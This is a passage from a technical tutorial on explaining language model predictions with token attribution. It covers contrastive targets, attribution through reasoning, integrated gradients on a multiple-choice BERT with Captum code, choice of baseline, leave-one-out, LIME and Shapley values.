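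In the largest model, Lieberum and colleagues found attention heads that, at the last position of the prompt, attend strongly to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output. Another head, much earlier in the network, brings information about the correct option's content to that position. An attribution of the letter can therefore give much of the credit to the label "A" in the prompt and less to "good mood". This attribution can be perfectly faithful, since the model uses the label to produce the letter, but its target includes formatting as well as the choice between options.

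Subtracting the mean score of the answer letters removes the part of the formatting's effect that is the same for every letter. Suppose the words "The answer is" raise the score of every letter from A to D by 5, while "hummed" raises only A's score, by 1. If we explain A's raw score, the formatting ranks above "hummed". If we first subtract the mean of the four letter scores, the formatting contributes 0 and "hummed" contributes 0.75. With only two letters, A's score minus the mean is half the difference between the two scores.

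Lieberum and colleagues considered subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary instead. That target keeps the evidence that the next token should be a letter, which matters for studying how the model follows the format. They chose the mean over A to D because they wanted to know how the model picks the right option. With either target, the label "A" in the prompt can still raise the score for A without raising the score for B, so it can get a large share of the gap.

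Formatting also crowds out other evidence in models that process images. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly counts two dogs in a picture. With two existing attribution methods, none of the ten highest-scoring tokens came from the image, and many were option letters, punctuation and words from the question. Yuan and colleagues rescale the image and text scores to match how much the response's log-probability falls when either the image or the text is missing. With their full method, seven of the top ten tokens came from the image.

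### When the model reasons before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer depends on the question partly through that reasoning. If the target is the final answer and the reasoning stays fixed, a gradient at "hummed" measures the word's direct effect on the answer but leaves out its effect through the reasoning.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran an early study with this target in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 50 questions from each of four datasets, including CommonsenseQA, and prompted it either to answer directly or to explain first. They labelled the relevant words in each question by hand and computed ordinary and contrastive scores for the final answer token. Explaining first lowered the relevant words' scores on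 all four datasets. It also made those scores more stable when the researchers reworded questions or sampled new responses.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer text diluted the scores. The stability may have the same cause, since smaller scores also vary less in absolute terms. GPT-J was too small to gain much from reasoning, and its accuracy improved on only one of the four datasets. These results may therefore not carry over to models that depend on reasoning.

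Pan, Liu and colleagues measured the problem on a newer model, Qwen-3 8B, in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026). The task was to find several facts in a long text, and the model answered correctly both with and without reasoning. When they attributed the final answer, the reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total score, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. When they ranked the input tokens alone, the share of key tokens in the top 10% fell from 26% for direct answers to below 10% with reasoning. Reasoning tokens couldn't have crowded out the key tokens in this ranking, because it excluded them, so the ranking of the input tokens themselves had become worse.

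#### Passing the credit back

One remedy is to attribute the reasoning as well and pass its credit back to the question. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, start by attributing each generated token or sentence to everything before it. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The results form a matrix M, whose entry M_ij is the share of item i's score that comes directly from item j. Multiplying shares along a path gives the influence through that path, and adding up all the paths gives the total:

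```
total influence = M + M² + M³ + … = M(I − M)⁻¹
```

The sum has a finite number of terms, because later text can't influence earlier text.

Suppose a model answers the humming question by writing "People hum when they are happy" and then "A". Suppose also that the final "A" gets 0.7 of its score from that sentence, 0.2 from the label "A" in the prompt and 0.1 from "hummed", while the sentence gets 0.9 of its own score from "hummed" and 0.1 from the label. Attributing the final "A" directly to the prompt ranks the label (0.2) above "hummed" (0.1). Passing the sentence's 0.7 share back to the prompt reverses the order, because "hummed" then gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and the label gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

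Walker and Ewetz tested passing credit back with five attribution methods on four Llama and Qwen models. On maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured how many of the relevant sentences received roughly equal credit. Passing credit back improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. But a model may rely on one relevant sentence more than another, and a faithful map would then score lower. They also ran deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring sentences and measure how fast the probability of the original output falls. These tests don't assume equal credit, and passing credit back did better in all of them.

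Because the shares can't be negative, "hummed" gets zero influence on any intermediate step it counts against. Walker and Ewetz accept this limitation because negative values make the totals unstable as they pass through many steps. The resulting map can therefore show which words the model used but not which ones counted against its answer.

Attributing thousands of reasoning tokens one by one is also slow. Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace adds up the vectors in a span of text and treats the sum as one target, so it needs only one pass for each step back through the reasoning. Each pass gives the reasoning tokens scores, which become their weights in the next pass's target. FlashTrace ran over 130 times faster than existing methods, and a single extra pass improved faithfulness.

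Following only a few steps can miss evidence that spreads across many weak paths. Yuan and colleagues describe a picture where an officer's cap supports the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following the single strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, they removed the highest-scoring image and text tokens first and measured the area under the response's probability curve. A lower area is better, and their method reduced it by 18.0% compared with earlier methods. Without the indirect paths, the area rose from 0.187 to 0.273, so those paths contributed much of the improvement.

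#### Explaining the whole response

We can include the reasoning in the output we explain, instead of passing credit back from the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the log-probability of a fixed response, including its reasoning. It compares the original prompt with one where an end-of-text token replaces every word to be explained, then divides the difference in log-probability among those words. The scores add up to this difference, and each can be positive or negative, so they can show which words oppose the response as well as which support it.

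DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks when compared with FlashTrace and five other methods on Qwen3-8B. The table shows four of the tasks. Lower deletion scores are better. "Evidence found" is the share of the relevant text that appears in the top 10% of input tokens.

| Task | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
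|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Look up 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 20% | 25% |
| Maths problems | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |

DeltaTrace found more of the relevant text on all three retrieval tasks but did worse on the deletion test when the model had to look up several keys, so the two measures can rank methods differently on the same responses. The deletion test also resembles DeltaTrace's target, because it replaces words with the same end-of-text token and measures the log-probability of the same full response. This probably helps DeltaTrace, so its gains in finding relevant text are the stronger result.

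For a multiple-choice question, however, the full response may be too broad an output to explain. Most of its log-probability comes from the wording of the reasoning, and an input word can make that wording more likely without favouring A over B. DeltaTrace can also explain a chosen span, such as the answer alone, but then the reasoning stays fixed again.

#### One piece of reasoning or many

The reasoning steps can also receive scores. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning in turn, and measure how the average log-probability of each later sentence changes. They then fit a linear model to these changes. Because they remove only one sentence at a time and put no penalty on the coefficients, each sentence's coefficient equals the fall in log-probability that its removal causes. The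 method needs one pass through the model per sentence and explains every later step as well as the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored up to 15–30% better than an earlier masking method on a perturbation test, depending on the model.

That earlier method comes from *Thought Anchors* (2025), which also measures importance in a different way. For each sentence, it compares the final answers of 100 new continuations, some following the original sentence and others following a sentence with a different meaning. The most influential sentences are typically those where the model makes a plan or backtracks.

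The two approaches can give different results for the same sentence. Suppose a model writes "People hum when they are happy", then "So she was in a good mood", and then "A". Removing the first sentence from the fixed text may barely change the probability of "A", since the second sentence still implies the answer. But if the model had written "People hum when they are anxious" instead, new continuations might well have ended in "B". Wei and colleagues' target is suited to finding what supports the text the model wrote, while resampling is suited to finding what would have changed the answer but requires generating many new responses for every sentence.

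## Integrated gradients on BERT, step by step

A gradient describes only how the output responds close to the input. If the output has levelled off there, the gradient can be zero even for an input that made a large difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one variable:

```
f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),   where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
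```

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Moving x from 0 to 2 therefore raises the output by 1. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient length and gradient × input both give x a score of 0.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. BERT's outputs can level off in the same way, for example when an option's probability is close to 1.

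### The formula and its axioms

Write e for the embeddings of the whole input, e′ for the embeddings of the baseline, and F for the target output. Each component k of token i gets a score, and the token's score is their sum:

```
IG_ik = (e_ik − e′_ik) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂e_ik dα,   with the gradient taken at e′ + α(e − e′)
φ_i   = Σ_k IG_ik
```

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the tokens move together in a straight line from the baseline to their real embeddings.

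Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from axioms because they found no experiment that could separate the errors of an attribution method from the model's own errors and from the effects of unnatural test inputs. They start with two:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores, however they compute that output.

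Integrated gradients satisfies both sensitivity and implementation invariance. Plain gradients violate sensitivity, as the example shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output back through the network using their own rules, satisfy sensitivity but violate implementation invariance.

It also satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

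```
Σ_i φ_i = F(e) − F(e′)
```

Linearity is useful for multiple-choice questions. The scores for S_A − S_B equal the scores for S_A minus the scores for S_B, provided the baselines are the same.

Every path from the baseline to the input gives a method that satisfies the axioms, but the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Methods that average over several paths can also treat them alike, yet give different results from integrated gradients. For example, take F = min(x_1, x_2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x_1 all the credit, because x_1 is the smaller value along the whole path. Changing the inputs one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

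### How many steps?

The integral has no simple formula for a network like BERT, so software approximates it by adding up gradients at a finite number of points. It can be worked out by hand for F = x_1 · x_2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). On the straight path both variables equal α, so the gradient with respect to x_1 is α. Its average as α goes from 0 to 1 is 0.5, and each variable gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the change in F. Gradient × input gives each variable 1, for a total of 2, which is the same double counting as in the "good" and "mood" example.

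Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a right-hand sum, which takes the gradient at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 and averages the m values. With 4 steps, the average is (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1) / 4 = 0.625.

| Steps | Score of each variable | Sum of the scores | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Exact integral | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

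The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output. We can compute it without knowing the exact scores, so a large gap is a useful sign of too few steps. Taking each gradient at the middle of its step would give exactly 0.5 here even with 4 steps, so the summation rule matters as well as the number of steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the gap within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Some recent work uses far fewer: *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses 8 steps on vision-language models.

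A small gap shows that the integral was computed accurately, but the attributions may still be unfaithful to the model. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 on a BERT sentiment classifier, which cut the gap from 0.304 to 0.055. Comprehensiveness barely changed, going from 0.345 to 0.352. It measures how far the predicted class's probability falls when the top 20% of tokens are removed, so the ranking of the top words had apparently settled by 50 steps, while the attributions' total was still changing.

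### The procedure for a multiple-choice BERT

*Captum* (2020) describes an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, and the library's BERT tutorial is a common starting point. The tutorial uses a model that predicts where an answer starts and ends in a passage. The tutorial's code fails on BertForMultipleChoice, the multiple-choice class in Hugging Face's transformers library.

The tutorial's code fails on BertForMultipleChoice because it supplies two input dimensions, while the class expects three: questions, options and tokens. Given 16 questions with 5 options of 128 tokens each, the class flattens them into 80 sequences, computes 80 option scores and arranges these in 16 rows of 5. Given the tutorial's input with a sequence of 260 tokens, it treats the sequence as one question with 260 options, computes a single score, and stops with an error when it can't arrange that score in rows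 of 260. The tutorial also looks up the position of the correct answer in the passage, a step that doesn't apply when the target is an option score.

The following code avoids both problems for the humming question. It explains the gap between the two option scores.

```
model.eval()
embed = model.get_input_embeddings()

def gap(x, segments, mask):            # x: [steps, 2 options, 16 tokens, 768]
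    s = model(inputs_embeds=x, token_type_ids=segments,
              attention_mask=mask).logits        # [steps, 2 options]
    return s[:, 0] - s[:, 1]

x  = embed(token_ids).detach()         # token_ids: [1, 2, 16]
x0 = embed(baseline_ids).detach()      # same shape, words replaced

attr, delta = IntegratedGradients(gap).attribute(
    x, baselines=x0, additional_forward_args=(segments, mask),
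    n_steps=50, return_convergence_delta=True)
scores = attr.sum(dim=-1)              # [1, 2 options, 16 tokens]
```

1. Write a function that returns one target output. Here `gap` returns S_A − S_B. The call to `model.eval()` turns off dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the network during training and would make the output differ from step to step.

2. Keep the options dimension. The nervousness sequence is three tokens shorter than the good-mood one, so it needs three [PAD] tokens at the end. The attention mask stops BERT from attending to them.

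3. Attribute at the embedding layer, because token numbers have no gradient. Captum's tutorial on visual question answering offers two solutions: wrap the embedding layer so that the model accepts vectors, or use a layer method that accepts token numbers and attributes to the layer's output. It recommends the layer method as more flexible. The code above passes word vectors directly, and BERT adds the position and segment vectors itself.

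4. Build the baseline by replacing every word token and full stop with the chosen baseline token. With [PAD], the baseline for the good-mood sequence is [CLS], seven [PAD] tokens for the option, [SEP], six [PAD] tokens for the premise and [SEP]. These [PAD] tokens stand in for words, so the attention mask must stay on for them.

5. Keep the special tokens fixed. [CLS] and [SEP] are the same in the input and the baseline, so e_i − e′_i is zero and their scores are exactly zero. Sundararajan and colleagues did the same with the start and end markers of their translation model. The map therefore can't show how much BERT relies on [SEP].

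6. Add up the 768 signed components for each token. Taking the length of this vector instead, as Liu and colleagues do, loses the sign and breaks completeness.

7. Merge word pieces by adding their scores, which preserves the total. RoBERTa's tokenizer splits "unmotivated" into three tokens, for example, and Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, add the three scores to get one for the word. *LRG at SemEval-2021 Task 4* (2021) matches tokens to words by their character positions, for a BERT model that fills a blank from a list of options. The two copies of "hummed" can also be added, because the target already includes the minus sign for the second option.

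8. Check completeness. `delta` is the sum of the scores minus F(e) − F(e′). If it is more than about 5% of that difference, increase the number of steps. When the difference itself is near zero, the percentage is unstable and the absolute gap is more informative.

The check works only before the scores are rescaled for display. Captum's tutorial divides the scores by their norm, so they no longer add up to the change in output. Potts's *Analysis methods in NLP* also subtracts the mean score first, so a word that slightly supported the prediction can appear to oppose it.

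Suppose BERT scores the two options for the humming question 2.0 and 0.5, a gap of 1.5, and the gap at the baseline is 0.1. The word scores should then add up to 1.4. If they add up to 1.37, the error is about 2%, and 50 steps are enough.

BERT can still score one option higher than the other at the baseline, where all the words are gone, because the options keep their lengths of seven and four tokens. If both options had the same length, their baseline sequences would be identical and the gap would be exactly 0. When the lengths differ, any bias BERT has toward longer or shorter options remains in F(e′) and is not attributed to any word.

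Step 3 can also go wrong if the baseline sets the whole sum of word, position and segment vectors to zero. BERT normalises this sum, so nearly all the change in the model's output would happen in a tiny stretch of the path next to the baseline. Fifty evenly spaced steps would miss it, and every word would score about zero. The completeness check would reveal the error. Two ways to avoid it are to zero only the word vectors, or to attribute to the output of the complete embedding layer, after normalisation, as Potts does. They follow different paths and can give different scores.

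### What each baseline asks

The baseline defines what the scores are measured against, so changing it changes the question.

| Baseline | What the scores divide up |
|---|---|
| Zero vectors | the change in output as the word vectors grow from zero to their full size |
| [PAD] | what the words add to a filler sequence of the same length |
| [MASK] | what BERT gains from knowing which words are there, rather than only that there are words |
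| Empty question | what the question adds when the passage and options are already there |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For text, they use embedding vectors of all zeros. No actual text produces these vectors, but training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero, so a zero vector is a natural way to represent a word with no importance.

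Enguehard argues for using [MASK] as the baseline instead. BERT never learns a useful vector for [PAD], so that vector could happen to lie close to some word and far from others. Pre-training does teach BERT to treat [MASK] as a stand-in for any word. This argument is good but incomplete, because pre-training hides only a minority of the words in a text, so a sequence made up entirely of [MASK] tokens is unfamiliar to BERT too. GPT-style models usually have no mask token, so Enguehard suggests [PAD] for them. Diffusion language models do have one, because they generate text by filling in masked tokens. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the whole prompt as the baseline, so that the scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. Only this total is a causal effect, because a single token's score may not equal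 the effect of inserting that token alone.

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) introduces the empty question, a baseline that replaces the question's words with padding but keeps the passage, table or image. This suits RACE, where padding the passage too would spread the scores over several hundred passage tokens. In COPA, BERT doesn't receive the question's words, but we can pad the premise instead and keep both options. F(e′) is then BERT's preference based on the options alone. If the gap is 1.5 with the premise and 1.3 without it, the premise words' scores add up to only 0.2, which suggests that the model relies on a shortcut in the options.

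A poorly chosen baseline can also hide an effect. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) constructs an example in which a ReLU unit stays off along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives every input a score of zero. Zero is the correct answer for that baseline, because the output is zero at both ends of the path and there is no change to divide among the inputs, though HETA presents the result as a failure of the method. A baseline on the other side of the unit's threshold would give non-zero scores.

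#### Measured differences between baselines

Enguehard tested [PAD] and [MASK] on BERT with three sets of film reviews. The table gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Its last two rows show variants that change the path.

| Method | SST-2, [PAD] | SST-2, [MASK] | IMDB, [PAD] | IMDB, [MASK] | Rotten Tomatoes, [PAD] | Rotten Tomatoes, [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
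| Integrated gradients | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.307 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.267 | 0.293 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.352 | 0.364 | 0.360 | 0.390 |

Switching the baseline from [PAD] to [MASK] raised integrated gradients' score by about half on two datasets and more than doubled it on IMDB. Gradient × input doesn't use either token, and its results hardly changed, so the test itself was about equally hard with both baselines. Integrated gradients beat gradient × input with either baseline, but the comparison doesn't include gradient length, which did much better than gradient × input at finding planted words.

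Aghababaei and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025, using a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour. They tested zero vectors, [PAD], [MASK] and the average embedding as baselines on four collections of tweets, film reviews and personal stories, with 300 steps. All four performed similarly, but [MASK] was consistently the worst at identifying important words. They chose zero vectors, partly because the model's output at that baseline was usually closest to zero.

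[MASK] also clearly beat [PAD] on Enguehard's RoBERTa sentiment classifiers, so the type of model doesn't explain the disagreement. The two studies differ in their tasks, and Aghababaei and colleagues rank words by the absolute value of their scores. For a multiple-choice BERT, [MASK] is a reasonable first baseline to try, since it clearly beat [PAD] on all three of Enguehard's BERT classifiers. But neither study used multiple-choice questions, so the calculation is worth repeating with zero vectors. If the top words change, a single map would not show how much the result depends on the baseline.

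### Trouble near the baseline

With any baseline that removes all the words, the early part of the path runs through inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. Liu and colleagues examined this problem in generative models, using a baseline of zero vectors and 20 steps. At α = 0.01, when the input is almost empty, the gradients were very large and concentrated on the first few tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of these models to attend strongly to early positions whatever words are there. The large gradients from this part of the path dominated the average.

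On Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing the top tokens chosen by integrated gradients lowered the correct word's log-probability by an average of 0.69 on a test of long-range context. Tokens chosen by gradient × input lowered it by 1.12, with about a twentieth of the computation. The two methods performed about equally on the Qwen models. On Gemma 3, the result depended on the model's size and the task. Integrated gradients did worse on the 1-billion-parameter model (0.69 versus 1.56) but better on translation with the 4-billion-parameter model (1.34 versus 1.17). Both Gemma differences disappeared when Liu and colleagues replaced the top tokens with padding instead of zeros, but the Llama difference remained.

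By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025), which presents a method for steering language and vision-language models while they run, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The evidence on generative models is therefore mixed, and the Llama results concern only one baseline, with every token set to zero. Keeping the first token fixed might reduce the distortion.

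We can check for this problem on BERT without computing any more gradients, because the method already computes one at every step. If most of a word's score comes from steps with α below 0.1, the score mainly describes how BERT handles a nearly empty sentence.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives these early steps less weight. It averages the results for many baselines on the straight line between the original baseline and the input. This is equivalent to a single integral in which the weight of each gradient grows with α. The scores add up to F(e) minus the average output over the sampled baselines, instead of F(e) − F(e′). For F = x_1 · x_2 with evenly spread baselines, each variable gets 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the total is 2/3. This total is correct for the method, but the usual completeness check would show an error that more steps can't fix.

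### Paths through real words

The points between "mood" and the baseline don't correspond to words either. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. The method searches the current word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space for an anchor word. It then adjusts the anchor so that each of its components lies between the current word and the baseline, and repeats from the anchor until the path has enough points.

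For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0), and the path has 4 steps. If the anchor is at (3, 5), its first component is between 0 and 4, but its second isn't between 0 and 2. The method replaces the 5 with 1.5, which is one quarter of the way from 2 to 0, so the next point on the path is (3, 1.5).

With a [PAD] baseline, this method beat ordinary integrated gradients and three other methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On BERT and SST-2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.237 to 0.292. But staying closer to real words didn't always help. The version whose path stayed closest to them cut the average distance to the nearest word from 0.302 to 0.173 and had a comprehensiveness of 0.272. The version that reached 0.292 cut the distance only to 0.249.

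Adding steps changes this path because it then passes through more words, so the completeness gap can grow rather than shrink. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between the existing points. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, three rounds of this cut the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, although the method then did slightly worse on another word-removal test.

Enguehard's table shows that much of the advantage depended on the baseline. With [MASK] as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than the discretized version on all three datasets. A better baseline helped more than a path through real words, and it required no search. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another path near real words and reports better results than existing methods on almost all its measures, for both question answering and sentiment.

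### One word at a time

Enguehard's variant, sequential integrated gradients, addresses a different weakness of the straight path. When all the words move together, the intermediate points may mean something quite different from the original sentence. The variant instead moves one word at a time from [MASK] to its real embedding, while the others keep their real values.

It had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT in all three datasets, and it did about equally well with [PAD] and [MASK]. But it is slow, because every word needs its own path. Explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT on one GPU. Reducing the steps to 10 made it faster and still gave 0.373 on SST-2, against 0.352 for ordinary integrated gradients with 250 steps.

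Aghababaei and colleagues, however, found that the sequential version improved only comprehensiveness on their model, and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version.

Completeness makes most of this computation unnecessary. Only one word moves on each path, so its components' scores add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked:

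```
Σ_k SIG_ik = F(sentence) − F(sentence with word i masked)
```

Enguehard states this equation as a property of the method. It means that, apart from numerical error and a final rescaling, the token score is the effect of masking the word. Computing this effect takes one forward pass of BERT per word and no gradients. The result also helps explain the good scores on comprehensiveness, which also measures what happens when words are missing.

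The equation also shows that the method's scores need not add up to the total change in the output. For F = x_1 · x_2, moving one variable at a time gives each a score of 1, so the total is 2 again. On SST-2 with 50 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the total change from a fully masked sentence by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients, and adding steps can't eliminate this method's mismatch.

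## Scoring words by removing or masking them

Masking a word and running BERT again measures how much the output depends on that word, without needing gradients. Sequential integrated gradients gives almost the same number but takes much more computation. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 methods that work by removing parts of the input, including one that slides a grey square across an image. Three choices define each method: how to remove a part, which output to measure, and how to turn the measurements into scores. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values differ mainly in how they compute the scores.

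### Leaving out one word

Leave-one-out removes each word in turn and records how far the target output F falls:

```
φ_i = F(x) − F(x without word i)
```

Scoring every word in a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each word. In a multiple-choice BERT, a premise word appears in every option's sequence, so removing it means rerunning all of them, while an option word appears in only one. The humming question has five premise words, six words in the first option and three in the second. Scoring all 14 words for the gap S_A − S_B requires running the model on 21 sequences: 2 originals, 10 for the premise and 9 for the options.

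Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored words in film reviews by setting each word's vector to zero and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative, which means the network did better without the word. The word with the most negative score was "revelatory", in an unfavourable review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance". Negative scores can therefore help explain a model's mistakes. To study phrases as well as single words, Li and colleagues also trained a system to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction.

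### LIME

LIME removes many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe each altered text by a list z, where z_i is 1 if word i is still there and 0 if it is gone. The linear model g has one weight per word, and these weights are the attribution scores:

```
g(z) = w_0 + Σ_i w_i z_i
choose w to minimise  Σ_z π(z) (F(z) − g(z))²,  with at most K non-zero weights
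π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)
```

D is the distance between the altered text and the original, so texts that keep most of their words get more weight. The width σ controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read.

The model runs once per sample, and the user chooses the number of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 for one text classifier. With that fast classifier, an explanation took under 3 seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of a large image network took about 10 minutes.

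In one example, LIME exposed a shortcut in a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right 94% of the time on held-out data, but LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

If the model is far from linear even for texts close to the original, no set of weights describes it well. Users can check this by measuring how closely g matches F on the sampled texts.

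*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared LIME with several other methods for explaining BERT's predictions, giving each about 1,000 passes. LIME selected better words than gradients or integrated gradients did. But trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME at finding a small set that preserved the prediction, in 9 of 10 comparisons and by up to 21.5 points. Random search has an advantage in this test because it optimises the same measure the test uses. Still, a direct search is the better use of those passes if the only goal is to find a short set of words that is sufficient for the prediction.

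### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are words. Start with no words, put them back one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the equivalent formula over subsets S of the other words:

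```
φ_i = Σ_S  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S with i) − F(S) ]
```

They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the output with no words add up to the actual output. Integrated gradients' completeness is the same requirement.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
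- Consistency: if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, its score doesn't fall.

An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^n subsets of n words. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reproduces a COPA question with the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and the options "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut". The premise and either option together have 12 words, so each option has 4,096 subsets. The scores for the gap are the differences between the scores for the two options, so 8,192 sequences are enough, and BERT can process that many quickly.

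The high-school passages in RACE, which Lai and colleagues collected, average 353 words. The questions average about 10 words, and each of the four options about 6.

| Method | Runs per option | COPA question, 2 options | RACE question, 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 26 | about 1,480 |
| LIME with 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^n | 8,192 | more than 10^111 |

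For long texts, Shapley values have to come from a sample. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, without the limit K and with different weights:

```
π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, m) × m × (n − m) ],   m = number of words kept
```

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the n words. With 12 words, a text that keeps 1 or 11 words gets 252 times the weight of a text that keeps 6. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to a text that keeps only 1 word.

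*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses Kernel SHAP with 1,000 subsets on a current vision-language model. For one option of the COPA question, 1,000 would be about a quarter of all subsets. For one option of the RACE question, 1,000 runs wouldn't cover three complete orders of the words, so the scores would be very noisy. Scoring whole sentences of the passage instead reduces the number of players to perhaps 20, but doesn't show which words in a sentence mattered.

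### Either word, or both

Suppose the premise is "The woman hummed and smiled" and we have two invented models. The first raises the good-mood score from 0 to 1 if either "hummed" or "smiled" is present. The second raises it only if both words are present.

| Words present | Score if either suffices | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only "hummed" | 1 | 0 |
| only "smiled" | 1 | 0 |
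| both | 1 | 1 |

Leave-one-out gives both words an attribution of 0 in the either-word model, because either word alone is enough to keep the model's score the same. It gives both words 1 in the both-words model, because removing either one drops the score to 0. A reader of the either-word attributions would conclude that neither word mattered, although removing both would drop the score to 0.

Shapley values give each word 0.5 in both models. In the either-word model, the first word added raises the score, and in the both-words model, the second one does. Each word is added first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so the averages are the same. The values correctly add up to 1, but they don't distinguish the two models, even though deleting one word would have no effect in the either-word model and would remove the whole score in the both-words model.

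LIME's scores depend on how it weights the texts. If all four texts count equally, LIME also gives each word 0.5 in both models. If the full text has weight 1, each one-word text 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, LIME gives each word 0.2 in the either-word model and 0.8 in the both-words model. LIME's scores get closer to those of leave-one-out as the weighting favors texts closer to the full text.

A score for the pair tells the models apart:

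```
F(both) − F(only "hummed") − F(only "smiled") + F(neither)
```

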